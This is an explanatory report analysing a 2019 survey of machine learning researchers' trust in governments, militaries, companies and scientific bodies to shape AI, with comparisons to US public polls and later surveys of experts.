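# Which Actors AI Researchers Trusted to Shape AI: The 2019 Survey of NeurIPS and ICML Authors

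## Who was asked, and how answers became trust ratings

In the autumn of 2019, six researchers at Cornell University, the University of Pennsylvania and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford sent a questionnaire to about 3,000 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. The questionnaire included a question about how much recipients trusted particular governments, militaries, companies and scientific bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) published the answers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, beside those from a 2018 poll of the US public.

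They studied AI researchers because people who build the technology can spot new risks early and work on technical fixes. Employers also compete for these researchers, which gives them some choice about whom to work for. Zhang and colleagues compare them to the experts whose shared norms helped shape controls on nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Their example from AI is the protest at Google over Project Maven.

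Maven is a US Department of Defense program that Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, launched in April 2017. Its first task was to build computer-vision software for analysts who had more video than they could review, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. Google signed an 18-month contract that September to supply AI tools for drone footage. Its executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

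The contract became public in March 2018 (Belfield, *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). In April, employees circulated a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". Shane and Wakabayashi report in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 people signed it. By the start of June, the letter had more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen employees had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, then told staff that the company would not replace the contract when it expired in March 2019. In June 2018, Google also published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

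The questionnaire went out six months after the contract ended, when staff pressure looked effective. It looks less effective now, which makes it harder to defend the premise that employers must reckon with what AI researchers think. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 and has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Current and former staff told Nolan that their leverage had eroded, and one who resigned over Maven blamed layoffs and tighter control of internal communication.

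### The sample

Zhang and colleagues contacted people with papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. They chose these conferences to match a 2016 survey of AI researchers, and they also contacted authors from the 2015 meetings who had answered that survey. Of the 3,030 people they emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, which took a median of 17.4 minutes. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. Only 434 people, about 14% of those contacted, answered the trust question.

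*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same questionnaire, gives slightly different counts of 2,652 authors from 2018 and 352 people from the 2016 survey. It also reports that a technical error left some questions out of the questionnaire sent to some recipients, and that the researchers sent a corrected version in March 2020. The 2021 paper dates its answers to September and October 2019, so the correction probably did not affect the trust question.

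The respondents worked or studied in 27 countries, as Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues report in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a study of where the same 524 people would consider moving. The US had 209, the UK 54 and China only 21; the country is missing for 72. The choice of conferences also favors machine learning over other approaches to AI and perhaps theory over application, and it probably under-represents engineers in industry who build products and seldom publish.

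### The question and its routing

Respondents had to suppose that each organization was already in a position to "strongly shape" the development and use of advanced AI, then state how much trust they had in it "to do so in the best interests of the public". A researcher who thinks the United Nations has no power over AI can still give it the highest rating, because the question assumes that power and covers only how it would be used. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure confidence in an organization's benevolence and integrity, which is narrower than trust in the everyday sense.

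Each respondent was shown five actors, drawn at random from a list of 21 governments, militaries, companies and other bodies. For each one, they could choose no trust at all (scored 0), not too much (1), a fair amount (2), a great deal (3) or "I don't know". Showing each person only five actors kept the questionnaire short. Because the five were random, a gap between, say, Google and Amazon is unlikely to come from different kinds of people having rated them.

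That protection does not extend to the actors that only some respondents could draw:

- The US military and the Chinese military went only to people who did most of their research in the US or China, with an equal chance of either.
- The government and the military of the respondent's own country went only to people working outside the US.

A researcher in Toronto could therefore rate Canada's military but not the American one. A researcher in Boston could rate the American and Chinese militaries but saw no item about "your country". Everyone could rate the US and Chinese governments.

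Because of this routing, the figures for a respondent's own government and military combine opinions about many different states and leave out researchers in the US, the largest national group. The figures for the US and Chinese militaries come mostly from people working in the US, who gave 56 of the 60 answers about the US military and 60 of the 66 about the Chinese military. Zhang and colleagues dropped the few remaining answers from their main comparison, so the Chinese military's score there reflects only the views of people working in the US.

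### From answers to a trust rating

An actor's trust rating is the mean of the answers it received. Suppose 100 people rate an actor: 20 answer 3, 40 answer 2, 30 answer 1 and 10 answer 0. The rating is (60 + 80 + 30 + 0) / 100 = 1.70, a little below 2, which stands for "a fair amount". By convention, the calculation treats the step from no trust to "not too much" as equal to the step from "a fair amount" to "a great deal". The mean can also hide disagreement, since a rating of 1.5 could come from people who mostly chose the middle answers or from two groups who chose opposite extremes.

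The 434 people gave 2,288 answers, or about 5.3 each. That is slightly more than a draw of five actors per person should allow, and the authors do not explain the surplus. Most of the 21 actors received roughly 100 to 134 answers each, and the two named militaries received about half as many.

A different sample of a hundred researchers would, by chance, have produced a slightly different mean. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. In its simplest form, it is the standard deviation of the individual answers (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of answers, so halving the standard error takes four times as many people. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the mean. Over many repeats of the survey, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the mean that the survey was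 meant to estimate.

Facebook received 104 answers and had a trust rating of 0.58, with a standard error of 0.06. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about 0.46 to 0.70. Even the upper end is well below 1, the score for "not too much trust".

Comparing two actors means testing the gap between their ratings, because ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. The European Union's rating was 1.98 (standard error 0.06, interval 1.86 to 2.10) and the United Nations' was 1.74 (standard error 0.08, interval 1.58 to 1.90). The gap is 0.24 and its standard error is about √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, so it is well over two standard errors from zero. Zhang and colleagues' more exact test gives p = 0.010, which means that if researchers trusted the two equally, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about one in a hundred surveys.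 The difference is therefore statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The arithmetic is similar for most other pairs of actors, and gaps much under 0.2 are hard to tell from chance.

Three features of the authors' method bear on these figures.

Each person rated several actors, so the 2,288 answers are not independent. A trusting person, for example, may give every actor a higher rating. The paper therefore clusters its standard errors by respondent, treating all of one person's answers as a group. This matters most when it pools actors, as in an average for all technology companies.

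Testing 20 differences at the 0.05 threshold produces about one false positive on average, even if no real differences exist. The Holm correction guards against this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must fall below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once one fails, that result and all those after it count as unproven. The paper compares 20 actors with Alibaba, an arbitrary benchmark. The Chinese government's trust rating was 0.19 lower than Alibaba's, with a standard error of 0.075, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.012. Fourteen differences with smaller p-values had already passed, so the threshold for this one was 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008, and it did not pass.

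That example is relevant to the comparison between the EU and the UN, which has nearly the same p-value. This p-value comes from a separate test, and the authors do not state that they corrected it for multiple comparisons. The result is persuasive as a single comparison between two prominent international bodies, but it would be weaker evidence as one of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 actors.

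The authors replaced each "don't know" or missing answer with what they call the weighted overall mean. If that is the mean for the actor in question, its trust rating doesn't change, but the standard error comes out somewhat too small, because the filled-in values add to the count without adding any spread. If it is the mean across all actors, the rating of a little-known body moves toward the middle of the table. The problem is probably modest, because the authors' rule was to add a marker to their analysis whenever more than 10% of answers were "don't know" or missing, and their main analysis of trust has no such marker. A single obscure actor could still have exceeded that share.

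### Who did not answer

A standard error accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for differences between the people who replied and those who ignored the email. To check for this response bias, the survey team gathered public information on all 524 respondents and a random sample of 446 non-respondents. They measured seniority by h-index. An h-index of 14 means that a researcher has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.

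| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Current PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Male | 91% | 89% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Work in Europe | 33% | 28% |
| Work in Asia | 12% | 12% |

(Some people work in both academia and industry.)

The respondents were more junior and more academic than those who did not reply. In an analysis of all the traits together, academic employment and a lower h-index were each still associated with replying, and an overall test rejected the hypothesis that the two groups were alike. The large male majority among respondents, by contrast, reflects the field rather than who chose to reply. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias" and noted that their response rate was higher than in the other surveys of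 AI researchers they had reviewed.

That judgment seems fair for employment. They found no significant difference in trust between people with and without academic jobs, so having too many academics in the sample should not have moved the ratings much. The judgment is less certain for seniority, because their analysis did not include the h-index.

The larger problem is that respondents and nonrespondents may have differed in their opinions of actors such as the Pentagon or Facebook, which public records of jobs and citations don't show. A researcher angry about Maven may have been more willing to spend 17 minutes on questions about AI governance than a colleague with the same job and h-index who had no objection to military work. The table comparing careers would not reveal this difference. If the 86% who gave no trust answers would have rated an actor 0.3 higher on average than the 14% who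 did, the true figure would be about 0.26 above the published one, more than double the margin of error for Facebook.

Outsiders cannot explore such possibilities with the original answers. The authors had promised respondents privacy, and the field is small enough that a person's job, country and citation record could identify them. The authors therefore released group averages but withheld the individual data, so outsiders cannot, for instance, reweight the sample toward senior researchers or count how many people answered "I don't know" about each actor.

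## How researchers rated each actor

Researchers trusted scientific and international bodies most. Most Western technology companies ranked in the middle, and Facebook, the Chinese companies and the militaries near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues give figures for all 21 actors in their appendix.

| Actor | Trust rating | Standard error | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 0.06 | 104 |
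| Intergovernmental research organization (like CERN) | 2.08 | 0.06 | 114 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 0.06 | 114 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 0.06 | 103 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 0.08 | 122 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.08 | 113 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.07 | 118 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 0.09 | 99 |
| Google | 1.35 | 0.07 | 131 |
| Own country's government (outside the US) | 1.33 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 0.07 | 117 |
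| US government | 0.94 | 0.07 | 113 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.06 | 108 |
| Own country's military (outside the US) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 106 |
| US military (US-based researchers only) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.06 | 116 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.06 | 104 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.05 | 131 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.05 | 134 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.06 | 115 |
| Chinese military (US-based researchers only) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 60 |

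Only scientific organizations (95% confidence interval 2.00 to 2.24) and a CERN-like body (1.96 to 2.20) scored above 2, the value for "a fair amount of trust", and both did so only slightly. No actor came close to "a great deal of trust".

Many neighboring actors in the table have ratings too close to rank reliably. There is no statistically clear difference among scientific organizations, the CERN-like body and the EU, or among OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and the respondents' own governments, whose ratings all lie between 1.33 and 1.50. The same is true of Facebook, Alibaba and Baidu. Facebook's rating is about 0.02 above Alibaba's and Baidu's is about 0.06 below it, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 on each difference. Some actors overlap with more than one group. The Partnership on AI, for example, is rated clearly below scientific organizations but is hard to distinguish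 from either the EU or the UN.

### Scientific and international bodies

The five most trusted actors are neither companies nor national governments. Zhang and colleagues call the top-rated bodies "more neutral" and point out that they played a relatively small part in developing and managing AI.

The wording of the items may have helped the top two actors. The item on "non-governmental scientific organizations" gave one example, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, so some respondents were probably rating a body they belonged to. The other item described an intergovernmental organization for AI research modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Respondents had to imagine this organization, so it had no scandals or failures to count against it, while Google and the US government had long public records.

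That cannot be the whole explanation, since the EU, the UN and the Partnership on AI were real organizations and still scored higher than every company. Technology companies belong to the Partnership, alongside academics and civil society groups, yet it scored 1.89, while the ten companies in the survey averaged 0.98. Researchers may have trusted companies more when outsiders shared control, although they were not asked to explain their ratings.

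The EU's rating is harder to interpret. The authors intended the item to cover the EU's governing bodies, institutions within its borders such as universities, or both, but respondents saw only the words "The European Union (EU)". Some may have rated the European Commission and others European universities.

### Companies

Zhang and colleagues describe trust in most Western technology companies as "moderate", which overstates it. OpenAI, the most trusted, was rated exactly halfway between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount". Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and Apple were all closer to "not too much", and Amazon was below "not too much". Facebook was clearly the least trusted US company, at 0.30 below Amazon, a gap of more than three standard errors.

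In March 2019, six months before the survey, OpenAI announced that it would change from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company, which limits investors' returns. Researchers were therefore rating a laboratory that had already begun to become commercial. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, scored almost the same as Google.

The overall company average of 0.98 depends on which companies the authors chose to list, so it is not much use. Weighted by the number of answers, the average is about 1.18 for the seven Western companies and 0.58 for the three Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers trusted each Chinese company significantly less than every US company except Facebook. The closest pair is Tencent and Amazon, with Tencent 0.19 lower, a difference of only a little more than two standard errors.

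### Governments and militaries

Researchers trusted civilian government more than the armed forces. Those working outside the US gave their own governments an average rating of 1.33 and their own militaries 0.83, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Those working in the US gave the US government 1.11 and the US military 0.73.

The survey does not establish that researchers in the US trusted their government less than researchers elsewhere trusted theirs. People working in the US rated the US government 1.11 on average, and researchers elsewhere rated their own governments 1.33, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. The same is true of militaries, where the two averages were 0.73 and 0.83. The US government's overall rating of 0.94 is not directly comparable with the 1.33 because it includes foreign views of the US government. It combines the 55 answers from people working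 in the US with 58 others, which averaged about 0.78.

The Chinese government and military received the lowest ratings. Including the six respondents working in China who rated the Chinese military raises its score from 0.30 to 0.38, which means those six gave it an average of about 1.2. Six answers are very weak evidence, but a larger comparison, by where respondents had studied, shows a similar pattern.

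### First degrees from China and the US

The survey team used public information to find out where respondents earned their undergraduate degrees. The table compares those who earned them in the US with those who earned them in China, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Actor | US-educated | China-educated |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Western companies, pooled | 1.16 (189) | 1.56 (110) |
| Three Chinese companies, pooled | 0.46 (87) | 1.29 (54) |
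| Chinese government | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) |
| US government | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) |
| Chinese military | 0.27 (24) | 1.01 (16) |
| US military | 0.92 (17) | 0.56 (15) |
| European Union | 1.64 (25) | 2.06 (16) |
| Intergovernmental research organization | 2.13 (25) | 2.09 (12) |

China-educated respondents rated both Western and Chinese companies higher than US-educated respondents did, but by a much larger margin for Chinese companies. US-educated respondents rated Western companies 0.71 higher than Chinese ones, while China-educated respondents rated them only 0.27 higher. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the gap between Western and Chinese companies depends on where the respondent studied. Its size is the difference between the two gaps, 0.71 − 0.27 = 0.44.

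The interaction has a standard error of 0.154, which implies a p-value of about 0.005. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.001 in the main text, but their regression table supports the larger value. The result is statistically significant either way.

National loyalty alone does not explain these answers well. China-educated respondents rated Western companies higher than Chinese ones on average, and 0.39 higher than US-educated respondents rated them. They did not rate every actor higher than the US-educated group did. The two groups rated the US government and a CERN-like body about the same, and China-educated respondents seem to have trusted the US military less, although with 15 and 17 answers that difference could be chance. Familiarity with Chinese companies, national attachment and caution about criticizing the Chinese state could all have contributed, but the survey cannot separate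 them.

The gap over the Chinese government is the largest in the table. The China-educated group's figure comes from only 14 people and has a standard error of 0.16, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6. Even 1.0 is far above the US-educated group's 0.14, so the direction of the gap is clear even though its size is uncertain.

The higher ratings of the Chinese government came from people who had studied in China, not elsewhere in Asia. The 37 respondents with Asian first degrees who rated it gave it an average of 0.61. Without the 14 from China, the average for the remaining 23 was about 0.19, close to the 0.25 from those with European degrees and the 0.17 from those with North American ones.

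A claim such as "AI researchers distrust China" therefore depends heavily on who was in the sample. China-educated respondents gave only 14 of the 115 answers about the Chinese government, and everyone else's answers averaged about 0.25. If the two groups had counted equally, the government's rating would have been about 0.78, twice the published 0.38 but still below "not too much trust". Tencent, which the China-educated group rated at 1.59, would have risen to about 1.06 and passed Amazon at about 0.95.

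Even the answers from respondents educated in China do not represent researchers in China. This group gave 31 answers about the US and Chinese militaries, but people working in China gave only ten such answers in total, so at least 21 came from people working in the US. Respondents who left China to work abroad may have different views from colleagues who stayed.

Where respondents had studied seems to have mattered more than where they worked. US-educated respondents gave ratings 0.36 lower on average than China-educated ones, in a regression that controlled for the actor being rated, gender, workplace and country of work. In the same regression, the ratings of respondents working in the US, Europe or elsewhere did not differ significantly from those of respondents working in China.

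People with Asian first degrees rated the EU 2.15, compared with 1.96 among those with European degrees and 1.68 among those with North American degrees. Europeans' views of their own institutions therefore do not explain the EU's high rating. Each figure is based on about 30 answers.

### Academia and industry

The 2019 answers show no sign that researchers working in industry trusted technology companies more than academics did. The average score for the seven Western companies, weighted by the number of answers, was about 1.09 among industry respondents and 1.22 among academics. Google scored 1.25 in industry and 1.40 in academia, and Amazon scored 0.63 and 0.92. Facebook and Microsoft scored slightly higher among industry respondents, but with differences that chance could easily explain.

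These comparisons are uncertain because most of the industry figures come from 20 to 40 answers, and a few from 19. For example, OpenAI's industry rating of 1.21 comes from 19 people and has a standard error of 0.18, so its confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 1.57, which includes the academic rating of 1.55. Some respondents worked in both sectors and appear in both columns, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

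Academics and industry respondents appeared to disagree most clearly about scientific organizations, which academics rated 2.17 and industry respondents rated 1.77, a gap of nearly three standard errors. The gap for the US military was slightly wider, with ratings of 0.54 from academics and 1.00 from industry respondents, but it is less certain because only 39 academics and 19 industry respondents answered. By a rough calculation, these two gaps and those for Apple and Amazon each exceed two standard errors. With 21 actors to compare, however, about one gap that large should appear by chance even if the two groups agreed on every actor, and none of the four would pass a Holm correction. The gaps are a reason to repeat the question with more industry respondents.

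Unlike the 2019 survey, Pew Research Center's later survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that university experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence in companies' responsible use of AI. The results may differ partly because each industry respondent in 2019 rated a random selection of named companies, many of them probably competitors.

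### Whether later surveys repeated the question

No later survey of AI researchers appears to have repeated the trust question with the same actors, so there are no comparable ratings to show whether trust in, say, OpenAI or the US government has risen or fallen since 2019.

The largest candidate is a University College London (UCL) survey that ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 4,260 people. The team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints, a much broader group than authors at two machine learning conferences, and about 4% gave usable answers. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations.

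The UCL questions dealt with responsibility and influence, and the analysis reports no trust ratings for named companies or governments:

- Two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts.
- A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.
- Almost all agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups.
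- Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images.

On the last question, similar shares of researchers in academic roles (47%) and industry (43%) wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators.

These answers suggest unease about corporate power, but they cannot be converted into trust ratings. Someone can believe that Google has too much influence over research and still trust it more than Amazon. They can also trust developers while holding them responsible for their work.

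The UCL project came closest to the 2019 question when it asked who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, though choosing who should do a job is different from judging how well an existing body would do it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers and the public disagreed on this. The project took some questions from earlier British polling, in which the Alan Turing Institute (2023) found that an independent regulator was the public's most common choice, at 41%.

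The same difficulty affects Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), which covered 213 computer science professors at leading US universities in July and August. Asked who should regulate AI, 37% chose a federal agency, 22% a global organization or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. The low figure for the private sector resembles the 2019 results. The preference for a federal agency over a global body seems to reverse them, since US-based researchers in 2019 rated the UN (1.77) above the US government (1.11). But the professors were choosing a regulator, and they could prefer a new specialist agency for its legal power over US companies, regardless of their view of the government's motives. The 2019 question removed that consideration by having respondents assume that every actor already had the power to shape AI.

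Researchers have also answered questions about what companies and governments should do in particular cases. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on AI that might have experiences of its own, about 68% of 264 AI researchers agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now. The question measured support for a policy, not trust in developers to carry it out.

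## How the ratings compare with the US public's

Two of the survey's six authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had asked the American public similar questions in June 2018, 15 months before the researcher survey. The public trusted the US military far more than researchers did, and trusted scientific and international bodies far less. The two groups gave similar ratings to the US government and several large technology companies.

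### The public poll

The survey firm YouGov ran the poll online from June 6 to 14, 2018, and 2,000 US adults completed it. YouGov drew a random target sample of the adult population, then chose members of its online panel who matched the people in it on traits such as age and education. How well the results represent the public therefore depends on how well the matching and the later weighting worked.

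Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported how much confidence people had in various actors "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, to manage its development and use. Both questions used the same 0 to 3 scale as the researcher survey, with "confidence" in place of "trust". Each person rated five randomly drawn actors on each question. Zhang and Dafoe say that both questions covered 15 actors, but their questionnaire lists only 13 for managing AI, and those 13 account for all 10,000 answers to that question (five from each of 2,000 people).

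The US public had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, with 50% and 49% respectively expressing at least a fair amount of confidence. No actor reached 50% for managing AI. Facebook came last on both questions, and 41% of the public had no confidence at all in it to develop AI.

The poll came soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' personal data. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress about it in April. But the scandal cannot fully explain the public's low confidence in Facebook. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people in their July 2017 pilot survey already had much less confidence in Facebook than in other actors.

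### The matched actors

Eleven actors appeared in both surveys. The table gives the ratings from all researchers, from those working in the US, and from the public.

| Actor | All researchers | US-based researchers | US public | Public's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | – | 0.73 | 1.56 | Developing |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.06 | Managing |
| Intergovernmental research organization (like CERN) | 2.08 | 1.96 | 1.30 | Both |
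| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.35 | Managing |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.35 | Managing |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.05 | Managing |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.26 | Both |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.20 | Both |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.19 | Both |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.22 | Both |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.78 | Both |

("Both" means that Zhang and colleagues averaged the public's answers to the two questions.)

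The public's ratings have standard errors of 0.03 or 0.04, because 600 to 800 people rated each actor on each question. Most of the uncertainty in the gaps therefore comes from the researchers' ratings. The military gap is 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.11. Researchers rated the UN 0.68 higher than the public did, the CERN-like body 0.78 higher, scientific organizations 0.77 higher and the Partnership on AI 0.54 higher. All five gaps are more than seven standard errors from zero, so none is plausibly due to chance.

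The public also trusted Amazon and Facebook more than researchers did, by 0.34 and 0.20 respectively. The gaps for Microsoft, Google, Apple and the US government are all under 0.2, and none would remain significant after a Holm correction across the 11 comparisons.

Researchers and the public ranked the actors in a broadly similar order, apart from the military and the UN. Both ranked scientific organizations, the CERN-like body and the Partnership on AI above the US government, and Facebook last. The public ranked the military first of the 11 actors, but US-based researchers ranked it second to last. Researchers ranked the UN fourth, while the public rated it about the same as the US government.

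The public's ratings are also much closer together. They run from 0.78 to 1.56, a range half as wide as that of researchers' ratings of the matched actors, which run from 0.58 to 2.12. Nine of the public's 11 ratings lie between 1.05 and 1.35. A small change in wording could easily reorder those nine, but it would take a large change to move the UN below Amazon among researchers.

A rating near the middle can reflect divided opinions. For example, 29% of people had at least a fair amount of confidence in the UN, while 32% had none at all. About one in five answered "I don't know" about the less familiar bodies, even though they could read a short description of CERN or the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence by moving the cursor over the name.

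### Whether differences between the surveys explain the gaps

The public poll covered only Americans, while more than half of the researchers' answers came from people who worked outside the US or had no recorded country (70 of the 122 answers about the UN, for example). This difference does not explain why researchers rated the UN so much higher than the public did, because those working in the US rated it 1.77, slightly higher than researchers overall. They also rated scientific organizations and the CERN-like body far higher than the public did.

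A more serious problem is that the public rated the military only on developing AI and the UN only on managing it. Among the actors rated on both questions, the public rated Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the CERN-like body 0.09 to 0.16 higher on developing AI than on managing it, and Facebook 0.06 lower. If the military's rating had fallen by a similar amount on managing AI, it would have been about 1.4, still nearly twice the researchers' 0.73. If the UN's rating had risen by a similar amount on developing AI, it would have been about 1.2, more than 0.5 below the researchers' rating.

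The surveys also differed in that only researchers had to assume each actor could already shape advanced AI. A member of the public who thought the UN well-meaning but ineffective could therefore reasonably express little confidence in it, while one who admired the military's competence could rate it highly without having thought much about its motives. Both effects would widen the gaps, but neither survey can show by how much.

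The public's confidence in the military probably does not rest on competence alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests. Only 49% had that much confidence in it to develop AI. The military's high rating in the public poll may therefore reflect its general standing more than any view about its use of AI.

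Several actors can't be compared because only one group rated them. The public did not rate the Chinese government, the Chinese military or Chinese companies. Nor did it rate the European Union, which its survey listed only as an example of "international organizations", an item that scored 1.10. Researchers did not rate universities, NATO or US intelligence agencies.

Two other apparent matches are misleading:

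- **OpenAI.** Researchers gave OpenAI 1.50. The public gave 1.44 to "a non-profit AI research organization", with OpenAI as the example, before the company announced its move to a capped-profit structure.
- **Technology companies in general.** The paper's main chart shows researchers at 0.98 and the public at 1.33. The researchers' figure is an average for ten named companies, three of them Chinese, while the public was rating the words "tech companies". For the five companies that both groups rated by name, the simple averages are 1.06 and 1.13.

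### An inconsistency in the public's averages

Some of the public's averages in the 2021 paper do not match the answers they are supposed to combine. Facebook's average is 0.78 in the data behind the main chart. A more detailed table in the same appendix shows 0.85 for developing AI and 0.91 for managing it, so the average should be at least 0.85. The averages for Apple, Amazon and US intelligence agencies are also lower than each of their components. The number of answers for Apple is wrong too, because the chart data show 1,367, but the two questions received 697 and 775, a total of 1,472.

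The original 2019 report does not resolve the problem. It gives the percentage of people who chose each answer, so the means can be recalculated. Without the "don't know" answers, Facebook's mean is 0.79 for developing AI and 0.88 for managing it, and the midpoint between them is about 0.83. The individual answers to the public poll are on Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, so others could trace the error.

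The next table replaces each published average with the midpoint of the two answers in the detailed table.

| Actor | Researchers | Public, published average | Public, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental research organization (like CERN) | 2.08 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
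| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The main conclusions do not change. The public rated the military, the UN, scientific organizations, the Partnership on AI and the US government on one question each, and those figures are the same in both tables. Facebook is still last, and the gap between researchers' and the public's trust in it grows from 0.20 to 0.30. Researchers' lead in trust over the public shrinks to 0.08 for Google and 0.11 for Microsoft, both within the margin of error, while the gap for Apple grows to about 0.20, outside the margin. The paper therefore offers little evidence that researchers trusted Google or Microsoft more than the public did.

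The recalculation also suggests which "overall mean" replaced "don't know" answers. The replacement raised Facebook's score on developing AI from 0.79 to 0.85 and lowered the military's from 1.59 to 1.56. Both changes fit a replacement value of 1.2 to 1.3, close to the average for all the actors on that question. The replacement therefore pulled every actor's score toward the middle, but by too little to explain why the public's ratings are so close together. If researchers' "don't know" answers were replaced in the same way, the true differences between their ratings of actors may be slightly larger than the published ones.

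### Competition between the US and China

Both surveys also listed 13 problems that AI might cause or worsen. Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Researchers gave the risks of US-China competition 1.77, their lowest rating for any problem, while the public gave them 2.52. This gap of 0.75 was more than twice the next largest, which was over bias in hiring.

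Zhang and colleagues caution that their wording may have produced the low score. Researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them by trying to "carefully manage" them. But the public's question also named companies and governments, so this would explain the gap only if researchers doubted them much more than the public did.

The descriptions of the problem differed more. Researchers saw a single line about "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI". The public read about preventing an "arms race", with a warning that the two countries might deploy military systems they could not control and that accidents could escalate to involve nuclear weapons. The public also read longer descriptions of every other problem, and the gaps there were much smaller, so length alone does not explain this gap. The mention of an arms race and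 nuclear weapons may well have raised the public's score.

Nationality explains little of the gap. Researchers with US undergraduate degrees gave the problem 1.90, still 0.62 below the public's rating. Those with Chinese degrees, of whom there were only 17, gave it 2.26, and those with European degrees gave it 1.59. The public rated all 13 problems between 2.47 and 2.62, so it did not single out competition with China, and the unusual result is the researchers' low score.

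### Later polls of experts and the public

The closest later comparison comes from Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults in August and 1,013 AI experts living in the US, conducted from August to October. The table shows the share of each group with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
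| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts and the public gave similar answers to both questions, though experts were slightly less skeptical. Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business, so the overall expert figure depends on the mix of employers. Pew's experts were also a broader group than the 2019 sample, since Pew recruited from 21 conferences, including some on business, policy and ethics.

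This agrees with the earlier finding that researchers and the public rated the US government about equally. Pew did not report confidence in the military, the UN or scientific organizations, so its results do not show whether the larger gaps have lasted.

Pew's figures also don't show how far public trust has changed since 2018. In the public poll, 43% had little or no confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI in the public interest, compared with Pew's 59%. But Pew used a different panel and asked whether US companies would act "responsibly", so the difference could be due to method as well as a change in opinion.

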